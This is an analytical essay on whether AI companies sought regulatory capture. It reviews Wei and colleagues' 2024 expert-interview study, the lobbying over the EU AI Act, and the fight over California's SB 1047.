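# Chinmay Deshpande's co-authored 2024 paper and the debate over regulatory capture in AI

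## Two opposite charges of capture in 2023

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. In 2023, as governments began to write rules for ChatGPT and similar systems, two groups of critics accused AI companies of seeking it in opposite ways. One group said the leading companies were playing up the dangers of their own technology to win strict rules that would shut out rivals. The other said the companies were lobbying to weaken the rules.

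*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024) examined regulatory capture in AI through interviews with AI policy experts. Most of the experts worried about rules that are too weak, but the four authors declined to conclude that industry had captured American AI policy. How far these findings resolve the 2023 dispute depends on what each side had claimed and on what evidence.

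The older idea of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because a government can keep newcomers out of a market in ways the firms cannot. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly the main routes between cities and had not let a new airline onto them since 1938. This is entry-barrier capture. In the opposite form, weak-rule capture, industry influence leaves rules too weak, unenforced or absent. Modern scholars count both as capture, but Wei and colleagues observe that most people in the AI debate use the term only for Stigler's version.

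### Licenses, extinction and open models

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. According to a video summary that TIME ran with Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), Altman wanted a government agency to license the most powerful AI systems, with the authority to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards." Chief executives do not often ask for a licensing agency, but the request looked familiar to anyone who knew Stigler's argument that industries seek regulation for their own benefit.

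The worry is that licensing would burden small firms more than large ones, because much of the cost of getting a license is the same for both. The problem is worse for open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, run and modify. An agency can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. A strict licensing system might therefore not allow open models at all.

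Altman's partial answer came later that month, when OpenAI proposed in a post on the governance of superintelligence to exempt companies and open-source projects from licenses and audits as long as their models stayed below a significant capability threshold. The exemption would protect small developers who remain small, but it would do much less for a startup that hopes to catch up with OpenAI. OpenAI also had an obvious stake in where the threshold was set.

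Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the economist Bruce Yandle's image of Baptists and bootleggers to AI regulation in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World." During Prohibition in the United States, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction, and bootleggers profited from it. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI vendors and thereby protected them from startups and open-source competition. Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually win, and cited the banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, which were meant to restrain the biggest banks but left them bigger.

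Andreessen thus reasons that because some executives would profit from a cartel and are asking for licenses, the public will get a cartel. He bases the step from licenses to a cartel on an analogy with banking. He had a financial interest too, since his firm invests in startups. In December 2023 it led a funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open models that was by then fighting the European Union's AI law.

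The argument became a public quarrel at the end of October 2023, days before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that large technology firms were promoting the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" to prompt governments to impose tough rules, Business Insider reported. The word "lying," which was repeated in coverage of his remarks, was the outlet's. Altman was a natural target because he had signed a public letter on the danger that May. He was also a former student of Ng's, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). Ng's own businesses include the education companies DeepLearning.AI and Coursera and a fund that builds AI startups, which all gain when more people can build with AI freely.

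On October 29, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry." The post, which DailyAI reproduced, replied to Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for binding rules on AI. LeCun added that Tegmark and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were giving "ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. If regulation eliminated open models, LeCun expected a handful of companies on the US West Coast and in China to control what everyone reads and sees. Defending open models also suited Meta's commercial interests. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* noted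 that the company relied on openly released models such as LLaMA.

Clément Delangue made a milder version of the argument, which didn't assume that executives were cynical. Delangue runs Hugging Face, whose website hosts open models, so rules against such models would directly hurt its business. In a post that Wei and colleagues cite, he favored more research on catastrophic risks but added, "let's make sure it doesn't lead in the short-term to regulatory capture." He also worried that talk of future catastrophe would distract people from present problems such as bias and misinformation.

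On October 31, Mozilla published a joint statement that made a similar argument. The signatories, including LeCun and Ng, accepted that AI needs regulation but denied that tight proprietary control is the only way to make it safe. They warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had started its own open-source AI company that year.

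Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, replied to Ng on X that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which hardly fits a Big Tech conspiracy. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said, that Google was not seeking regulatory capture, and that governments needed to start discussing the risks early. Business Insider covered the dispute in *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023).

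Hinton's reply is good evidence that some people who warn of extinction have no product to protect. It is weaker evidence about the companies, because Andreessen's account also includes sincere believers, whom he calls Baptists. Hassabis's denial is what one would expect from Google whether or not the charge was true.

More importantly, no captured rule existed yet. No US law required a license to train or release a model, and President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required developers of the very largest models to report on their work but not to get permission for it. The accusation of entry-barrier capture in the United States was therefore a forecast. Wei and colleagues later questioned the sincerity of accusations that seem to serve the accuser's interests, including statements by Andreessen, LeCun and Delangue. Apparent self-interest is a reason to check these claims carefully,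 but it does not make them false, just as OpenAI's interest in licensing does not prove that powerful models are harmless.

### The fight over the EU's AI Act

Documents supported the opposite charge. In 2021 the European Commission had proposed the AI Act, a law that sorts AI systems by their uses. It bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones in areas such as employment and education, and leaves most others alone. General-purpose AI fits this scheme badly, because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants. Lawmakers had to decide whether the legal duties should fall on the company that builds the model or the one that puts it to a risky use, and a good deal of money depended on the choice.

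Perrigo, a correspondent for TIME, used freedom of information requests to obtain the Commission's records of its dealings with OpenAI, and reported on them on June 20, 2023. In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper that said of its language model, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." The company asked lawmakers to scrap an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work, and argued that requiring labels on such output would be enough. It also wanted exceptions for modest uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

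On June 14, 2023, the European Parliament approved a version without the amendment. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now thought an exemption in that version very much met OpenAI's wishes. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo.

Perrigo contrasted these requests with Altman's repeated calls for global regulation during his tour of world capitals that spring. The contrast is fair up to a point, but the white paper predates both the release of ChatGPT and the Senate hearing, and OpenAI replied that the draft law had changed substantially since then. The two positions are also compatible, since a company can want licenses for a few future models and light duties on the ones it sells today. Still, in the same month as the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply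 with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat.

OpenAI was a small part of a larger corporate lobbying effort. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates and campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings that senior Commission officials had held on AI in 2023. According to its *Byte by byte* (2023), 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 were with civil society groups, and one was with academics. The group also obtained papers that companies had sent to national governments. Google and Microsoft both wanted to remove a duty to disclose copyrighted training material, and Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts. Meta sent a 134-page table that put its own wording for dozens of provisions beside the drafts of the three EU institutions, so LeCun's phrase about massive corporate lobbying applied to his own employer.

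These papers are also relevant to the charge of entry-barrier capture. In October 2023 the negotiators were considering a top tier of stricter duties for the most capable models. Microsoft argued that the law should cover only that tier, while Google opposed the tier altogether. A company that hoped to burden small rivals with paperwork would presumably have asked for the opposite.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), the decisive factor was pressure from two European startups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued that the law should regulate uses rather than models. In a statement quoted by Willison (2023), he compared a foundation model (the usual term for general-purpose models in that debate) to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, and governments ban the malware, not the language. The comparison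 partly fails because a programming language does nothing until someone writes a program, whereas a finished model already has behavior that its maker can test. A firm that builds an application on the model often lacks the access to find or fix a flaw in it.

Mistral's best-connected advocate was Cédric O, a co-founding adviser who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. In office, O had said that Europe needed more AI regulation. In 2023 he wrote that the Act's provisions on foundation models would effectively ban European language models, and he helped start an open letter of protest from 150 companies. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, O's shares in Mistral had reportedly earned him 23 million euros, and France's ethics authority had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues in government. In Germany, Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries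 12 times between June and November 2023, and it made the same case for regulating only applications in its lobbying papers.

In November the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for foundation models, and the negotiations stalled. In a joint paper seen by Euractiv (2023), they proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Verdict quotes the governments as calling this "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct."

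O's case against the Act was essentially the entry-barrier argument that strict rules would stop European newcomers from ever challenging the Americans. Tegmark saw the same events as industry escaping regulation. In an exchange with O on X in late November, reported by Fortune (2023), Tegmark objected that former officeholders should keep out of politics related to their old portfolios. In another post that year he wrote "Classic regulatory capture" and accused AI companies of "trying to repeat the same trick." LeCun had accused Tegmark of helping companies capture regulation by asking for rules, whereas Tegmark applied the term to companies that resisted them. Tegmark's institute sells no AI, though its influence depends on people taking the danger seriously.

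After about 36 hours of talks, the Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2023. Developers of general-purpose AI must meet transparency duties. Models that pose "systemic risk" face heavier duties, including tests for serious risks. The final Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Open models below that level are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described industry attempts to widen this exemption and raise the compute threshold.

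Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable for us." In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest 15 million euros. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two companies had been planning the partnership during the negotiations, and Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory reported these suspicions without proof.

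### Did the lobbying change the law?

For any of this to count as capture, companies must have lobbied, their lobbying must have changed the law, and the change must have harmed the public. There is less evidence for each of these conditions than for the one before it.

Nobody disputes that the companies lobbied, but the case that they succeeded rests mainly on a match between what they requested and what the text later contained, which can have other causes. OpenAI was one of several companies that opposed a high-risk label for general-purpose AI. Some politicians disliked the label for their own reasons. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the Parliament, said that a similar proposal from March 2023 would treat many harmless activities as high-risk. Perrigo's documents show that OpenAI asked for changes and that the text changed in the direction it wanted, but not what the Parliament would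 have done without OpenAI's lobbying.

The most direct testimony of influence comes from France. Stanislas Polu, the founder of the startup Dust, dined with President Emmanuel Macron and people from Mistral. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Polu later marveled on Twitter that he could say something one week and see the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. This is one man's impression, and it is hard to say how much persuading the French and German governments needed, since both already wanted a national AI industry. The two governments also did not get everything they asked for, because the December deal kept binding duties for the largest models.

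Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß (2024), in *Platform lobbying*, met the same difficulty when they studied the Digital Services Act, an earlier EU law on online platforms. Using disclosure registers, internal documents and watchdog reports, they found plenty of lobbying, including high-level meetings, newspaper advertising and groups that spoke for small businesses with funding from Google, Amazon and Meta. They did not try to measure how much the lobbying changed the law, and suspected that doing so may be impossible. The public consultation alone drew 2,863 responses, and the final negotiations were held in private. They also warned of selection bias in the work of watchdog groups, which tend to write about the times companies seem to have won rather than the times policymakers turned them away.

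That warning applies to Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large technology companies "successfully captured" the making of the AI Act. It also applies to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a more systematic count that found 249 cases fitting patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles about the AI Act negotiations and three AI summits. The most common was the argument that regulation is unnecessary or excessive, with "regulation stifles innovation" a leading example. Such a count is good evidence of what companies and their allies were saying, but much weaker evidence of what effect it had.

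It is even harder to tell whether the public lost anything, as the compute threshold shows. Corporate Europe Observatory believed that in early 2024 only one model in the world, OpenAI's GPT-4, exceeded the threshold, and took this as a sign that the law would do little. Someone who feared entry barriers could see the same fact as good news, because the heaviest duties fell only on the market leader.

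## What the 2024 paper did and found

Wei and colleagues hoped to give these arguments a shared framework and to learn from people close to the policy process what companies were trying to get. They posted the paper online in October 2024 and published it in the proceedings of that year's AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

Kevin Wei, then at Harvard Law School and a fellow at the think tank RAND, organized the project, did most of the writing and conducted every interview. Carson Ezell helped design the study and collect the data. Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande independently coded the transcripts, marking where an interviewee mentioned a given policy goal, type of company or channel of influence. Both also helped with the analysis and editing. Deshpande later worked at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit that works on civil liberties and technology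 policy.

### A definition that covers both charges

Under the paper's definition, regulatory capture occurs only when industry influence causes a policy outcome that harms the public. Heavy lobbying that benefits the public does not qualify, nor does a harmful law that companies did not influence, even if they profit from it.

The harm can lie in the content of a rule, in its enforcement, or in the institutions that make and enforce it. Wei and colleagues count as harmful both rules too weak to protect the public and rules that keep new firms out of a market, so the definition covers both of the 2023 accusations. Enforcement can be harmful when, for example, a regulator makes exceptions for a favored company. Institutions can fail when an agency has too little money to do its job or a poor federal policy overrides state policies.

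The drawback of this breadth is that the authors do not settle what the public interest in AI is or which outcomes properly count as capture. Someone who values open competition could see a strict licensing law as capture, while someone who fears a catastrophe could see it as good policy, and the definition provides no way to resolve the disagreement.

For the second part of the definition, the authors sorted 15 mechanisms of influence into five groups.

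| Group | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy; procedural obstruction | A company repeatedly stalls the work of a standards committee |
| Incentive shaping | Donations and gifts; private threats; the revolving door between government and industry jobs | A company hires a legislator's chief of staff |
| Information capture | Agenda-setting; information management; information overload | A company describes the benefits of its technology to officials and leaves out the risks |
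| Cultural capture | Group identity; relationship networks; status | A regulator regularly plays golf with industry executives and starts to adopt their views |
| Indirect capture | Influence on academia, the media, private regulators such as auditors, and public opinion | A company pays for a university research lab |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems, goals and remedies policymakers consider. Information management means shaping what policymakers learn by selectively sharing, withholding or distorting information. The indirect mechanisms count as capture only if the academics, journalists or auditors then change policy for the worse.

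Accusing others of capture can also serve the accuser's interests. The authors' examples of doubtful sincerity include the statements by LeCun, Andreessen and Delangue, Andreessen Horowitz's written evidence to a House of Lords committee, and the Senate hearing at which Altman testified. They do not analyze any of these, so the list is only a warning about motives. They also cite Adler's (2021) study of how talk of capture helped legitimize the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry.

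### Seventeen interviews and 120 articles

Companies do much of their lobbying out of public view, so the authors interviewed experts. Wei held 17 interviews online in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. One was with a group, so there were slightly more than 17 interviewees. They included a current and a former congressional staffer, several academics, grantmakers at a foundation, and staff of advocacy groups and think tanks. Four interviews were with people at think tanks in the European Union or Britain, and the other 13 were mostly with experts in the United States.

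The authors found their interviewees through expert lists, web searches and personal referrals. They deliberately invited people of different ideological backgrounds, but the sample was not random. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

Wei asked each expert what AI regulation should achieve for the public, which companies were taking part in policymaking, and what those companies wanted. Wei then showed the expert a table of mechanisms and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy, whether the expert had seen them in action, and what might prevent them.

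The authors also conducted a scoping review, a broad survey of existing writing, by searching four research databases for texts that mentioned both AI policy and capture. They found 255 articles, of which Ezell kept 120. Most gave capture no more than a few sentences, usually as a warning attached to another proposal. None of the 120 discussed capture of the media, and only one discussed the influence that comes with status, though each came up in seven interviews.

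### What the experts described

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in nine. Status and media capture came up in seven each.

Under agenda-setting, Wei and colleagues report that companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, or that safety and innovation were at odds. An AI ethics researcher complained that attention to text and image generators meant police, military and surveillance uses were ignored. Others pointed to rules that companies had written for themselves, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which could become the starting point for legislation. Wei and colleagues added that self-regulation can often be beneficial. In the 2023 accusations, executives set the agenda by talking about extinction, but most of the company arguments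 these experts had heard about AI were against regulating it.

Advocacy included private meetings, dinners and panels. One expert said that elected officials "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. Public records also suggest that industry dominates this work. Cheng and Tanglis (2024), whom the authors cite, found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023 and that industry had hired 85 percent of them.

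One of the more specific stories involved the revolving door between government and industry. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum, a meeting on AI regulation. The aide's move may have helped Microsoft get the second seat, but Microsoft was also one of the largest companies in the field and might have had two seats anyway.

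Academic researchers often depend on companies for money and computing power, which can steer them toward questions useful to the companies. A former congressional staffer observed that a company can also support people "who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs," which means it does not have to change anyone's mind. This strategy resembles Andreessen's story of Baptists and bootleggers, but it works equally well for companies that want light rules.

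As an example of information management, one expert noted that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Companies gained influence through status partly by having executives who dismissed outside experts as "old" and told policymakers that the people who build AI are not afraid of it. As examples of influence over the media, experts mentioned sponsored articles and events that companies co-host with news outlets, though two of them said outlets can also be "super anti-tech."

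Most interviewees feared that all this would lead to weak regulation or none. They described exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and duties placed on the firms that deploy a model but not on its developer. Some also worried that rules would serve certain public goals and neglect others. Fewer discussed enforcement, since there were hardly any rules to enforce yet. But a grantmaker recalled that regulators had long failed to apply old rules to Facebook, where advertisers could target housing ads by race. Only three interviewees discussed companies using policy to affect competition.

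Most did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and the authors warned against saying so while the debates were ongoing. This fits slightly awkwardly with their definition, which counts an absence of regulation as a possible captured outcome, because the United States had very little regulation of general-purpose AI in early 2024. But the definition also requires that industry caused the absence, and Congress can fail to act because it is slow or divided.

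### How much the counts can tell

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but that count does not measure how much it changed policy. One well-placed exemption could matter more than years of speeches about China. Experts can also observe public talking points more easily than private threats, which few people witness and no interviewee named as a mechanism.

The interview method also affected the numbers. As the interviews went on, the authors added examples and mechanisms suggested by earlier interviewees to their table, so not everyone responded to the same list. Procedural obstruction may have been one of these additions. The authors credit it to an employee of a European think tank, the only person to mention it. They report very high agreement between the two coders but give no statistic, explaining that the coding was fairly easy and disagreements were few.

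The choice of interviewees probably matters more for the finding about competition. Leaving out employees of AI developers removed an obvious conflict of interest, but the interviewees also included no startup founders or venture capitalists, the people most likely to complain about entry barriers in 2023. The experts who took part mostly thought of regulation as protection. Preventing harm came up as a goal in 15 interviews, no other goal came up in more than seven, and innovation and competitiveness each came up in only a few. People with these priorities will naturally worry more about too little regulation than about too much.

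Wei's prepared questions were about what companies wanted in general, not whether they hoped to shut out rivals. Competition did not come up in 14 interviews, but that is weak evidence that those interviewees rejected the charge about entry barriers. It does show that a fairly varied group of experts raised other worries first when asked an open question.

Two of the three who discussed competition gave reasons for doubting the charge. An executive at an American think tank said that AI companies were not yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors, because they had not managed to commercialize their products. That argument was reasonable in early 2024 but is weaker now. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded $20 billion. OpenAI now has a market to defend, and its continuing heavy losses give it more reason to want fewer rivals pushing down prices. This makes the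 motive more plausible, but it is not evidence that any company has acted on it.

An economist raised the other doubt, saying that the worry about regulation shutting out rivals does not apply to "billion-dollar training runs." The reasoning is presumably that the cost of training already keeps most competitors out, so a license would make little difference. This is convincing for a small startup that wants to train a frontier model from scratch, but much less so for a rich competitor such as Meta, or for the many firms that adapt open models someone else paid to train. A rule against releasing model weights would hurt both kinds of company, whatever the cost of training.

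Stigler's entry-barrier theory had some support even in this sample. A former congressional staffer said large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would spare them new compliance costs while forcing competitors to meet the same standard.

### Remedies and the question of who pays

Most of the remedies in the paper would make policymakers less dependent on companies for knowledge. The authors want governments to hire more technical staff, and suggest fully funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards. They also favor stricter ethics rules for officials who leave for industry, more disclosure of lobbying, and reporting requirements that would let officials verify what companies tell them. They want civil society groups to have more access to policymaking, especially before anyone has drafted a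 bill, because the first draft determines much of what follows.

Most interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough, and many thought little could be done about cultural capture. The authors call their proposals preliminary.

In December 2024 RAND published a short brief by the same four authors. Longterm Wiki's *RAND research on AI regulatory capture* reproduces its recommendations, the first of which is to build robust civil society institutions, "such as with independent funding streams," meaning funding independent of industry. But money from outside the companies often comes from people who made their fortunes in technology, and such money was already controversial when Wei began the interviews.

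In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in Politico in October 2023, Bordelon (2023) reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bordelon described a network that was pushing policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of their agenda, "potentially boxing out other worries" and benefiting leading AI companies with ties to the network. Discussing the report in Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) named OpenAI and Anthropic among those companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

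According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), Politico reported two months later that RAND itself had received significant funding from Open Philanthropy and had played a critical part in President Biden's October 2023 order, including its reporting requirements for AI developers. Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) added that RAND was facing a wave of internal concern.

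RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to research "critical topics of the day" and share its findings. In a later letter to RAND, the Senate Commerce Committee wrote that a spokesperson had described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. The committee cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, and noted that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made in testimony to Congress. These accounts differ mainly on how much RAND wrote. Think tanks routinely advise governments, as Hiday suggested, but in his reply he did not address whether the funding affected the advice.

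A RAND center carried out the 2024 study, and gifts from unnamed RAND supporters paid for it. The paper covers only corporate influence, and its scoping review excluded articles that dealt only with non-industry influence. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that other special interests can influence policy in their own ways, and cite a study of the AI safety community as an example.

Still, they were inconsistent about what counted as industry. To illustrate how companies can pay for government jobs, they cite Politico's articles about Biden administration posts that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, helped fund. They also cite three articles by Bordelon on technology lobbying and industry-funded congressional staff, but not the one on Open Philanthropy's fellows. If Schmidt's money counts as industry influence, Moskovitz's arguably should too.

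Including it could have changed the paper's findings on entry-barrier capture. In 2024 letters quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Senator Ted Cruz claimed that large AI companies were using such fellows to advance "their own anti-competitive agenda" from inside the government. If that were true, it would fit the paper's category of indirect capture and support the accusation that few interviewees raised. If the fellows and their funders were acting on a sincere fear of AI, their influence would not meet the paper's definition of capture, whether it was good or bad for the public.

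There is little evidence for Cruz's version. Biden's order did not require licenses, and a shared funder does not prove that anyone followed instructions. The Washington Examiner gave the same caution about two officials with ties to another think tank.

Eight of the paper's 17 interviews were with people at think tanks, and several interviewees said that funders can influence think tanks much as they influence universities. Because the interviews were anonymous, outsiders cannot check who funded the institutions where these experts worked.

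## SB 1047 and the disputes that followed, 2024 to 2026

SB 1047 set off the biggest American fight over an AI safety law. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in the California legislature in February 2024. Wei finished interviewing experts for the 2024 paper that same month, so their answers are not evidence about the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, shortly before the paper appeared online. The fight still tested both of the 2023 accusations, because companies that had talked about regulation in general now had to take a position on a specific bill.

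### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered only models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Few if any models met both conditions at the time. Developers of covered models would have had to write plans for preventing catastrophes, such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million in damage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would have had to submit the plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. Developers of open models would not have had to turn off other people's copies.

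In the original version, a new state office called the Frontier Model Division would have overseen all this. Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, listed some of Anthropic's requests in its *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The company wanted the bill to drop the division, criminal penalties, and a duty on cloud providers to identify customers who bought large amounts of computing power. It also wanted the state to penalize developers only after a model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk.

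On August 15 a State Assembly committee passed amendments that abolished the division, moved some of its powers to an existing agency, and narrowed what the state could do before any harm occurred. The amended bill kept the duty on cloud providers, still required developers to hire outside auditors, and still let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt. In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as halfway between the original and its own version. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain.

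Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described his part in a post on December 7, 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Amodei wrote that he had personally drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, written most of the letter requesting amendments, and called the governor.

### Who stood where

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Meta told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would create legal uncertainty, as ThePrint reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, called the requirements premature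 and urged a veto.

The critics of 2023 opposed SB 1047, as did the companies they had accused. Ng objected that the bill regulated a technology when it should have regulated applications. LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz argued that it would endanger open models and the startups that build on them.

These positions are hard to reconcile with the charge of entry-barrier capture. Two of the three companies whose chiefs LeCun had named in 2023 fought the bill. The bill would also have done little to keep out startups, because its threshold exempted nearly all of them. Anthropic noted in its letter that the bill would affect "larger entities like Anthropic" while largely exempting smaller ones.

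Anthropic's support fits the accusation somewhat better. The safety plans in the bill resembled those that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted voluntarily, and Anthropic complained that some other companies still had none. A former congressional staffer had told Wei that a large company may want the law to require what it already does. The bill also would have made it easier to hold developers responsible for foreseeable misuse of their models. That would have been a bigger worry for Meta, which lets anyone modify its models, than for Anthropic, which runs Claude on servers it controls. But Google and OpenAI also had safety plans and controlled their main models, and they opposed the bill despite any advantage it might have given them over competitors.

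OpenAI's opposition is better evidence for the charge that companies were trying to weaken rules. The year after Altman asked the Senate for licensing, OpenAI opposed a state bill that required no license. Its preference for federal law is consistent with his testimony, which was about a federal agency. But Congress was not close to passing such a law, which Anthropic gave as a reason for California to act. A company could therefore support only federal regulation and give up very little.

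Several positions fit neither charge. Musk's company xAI was a year old and trying to catch up with OpenAI, so an entry barrier should have hurt it. Andreessen Horowitz opposed a bill that exempted most of the startups it invests in, though concern for open models could explain this. Some of the people involved had no model to sell. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly on August 19 that even the amended version had "substantial problems."

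### Was the veto regulatory capture?

Under the 2024 paper's definition, the veto was capture only if industry influence caused it and it went against the public interest.

The effect of lobbying should be easier to study for SB 1047 than for the EU's AI Act, because one person, Governor Newsom, decided to veto the bill and gave written reasons. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described an "intense lobbying campaign" by the tech industry to defeat the bill. The legislature still passed it, so if the lobbying worked, it did so by influencing Newsom.

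Some of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 resemble its opponents' arguments. In his veto message, he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system (Newsom, 2024). This is close to Ng's argument for regulating applications. Early in the message, Newsom also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

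Newsom's complaint about the threshold was different. He thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz seem unlikely to lobby California to pay more attention to small models. Newsom also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days.

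A skeptic could answer that a governor under pressure will look for a respectable objection. Newsom's later decision on SB 53, another bill by Wiener, gives this some support. He signed it in September 2025, though its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. If a threshold based on size was a good reason to veto SB 1047, it should have counted against SB 53 too. But SB 53 was also much milder. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require audits or the ability to shut a model down. Newsom may have objected less to the threshold than to the burden on the companies above it.

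Amodei's 2026 post contains the most direct testimony about the companies' influence on Newsom. Amodei, who was negotiating over the bill, recalled thinking that Newsom would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral. Anthropic then went beyond neutrality, but Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. Perhaps one company could not outweigh the rest, or Newsom had reasons of his own.

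Newsom may also have wanted to protect an industry that brings California jobs and tax revenue, and he would not have needed much lobbying to want that. A governor's ordinary concern for the state economy would not count as industry influence, although it is hard to separate from the warnings that companies like Meta were giving at the time. Industry probably influenced the veto, but nobody has shown that Newsom would have signed the bill without that influence.

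Even if the lobbying were proven decisive, the second part of the test would still have to be met. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity and said "we are all less safe as a result." Anthropic made a more specific case in its letter. At the time, no law stopped a company from misleading the public about its safety plans or test results. SB 1047 would have required honesty about both and made a company with a careless plan easier to sue after a disaster.

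Newsom thought SB 1047 might hold back useful innovation without covering the models that turned out to be dangerous. Even Anthropic worried that auditors might concentrate on the wrong things, because the science of preventing AI catastrophes was too new to have settled best practices.

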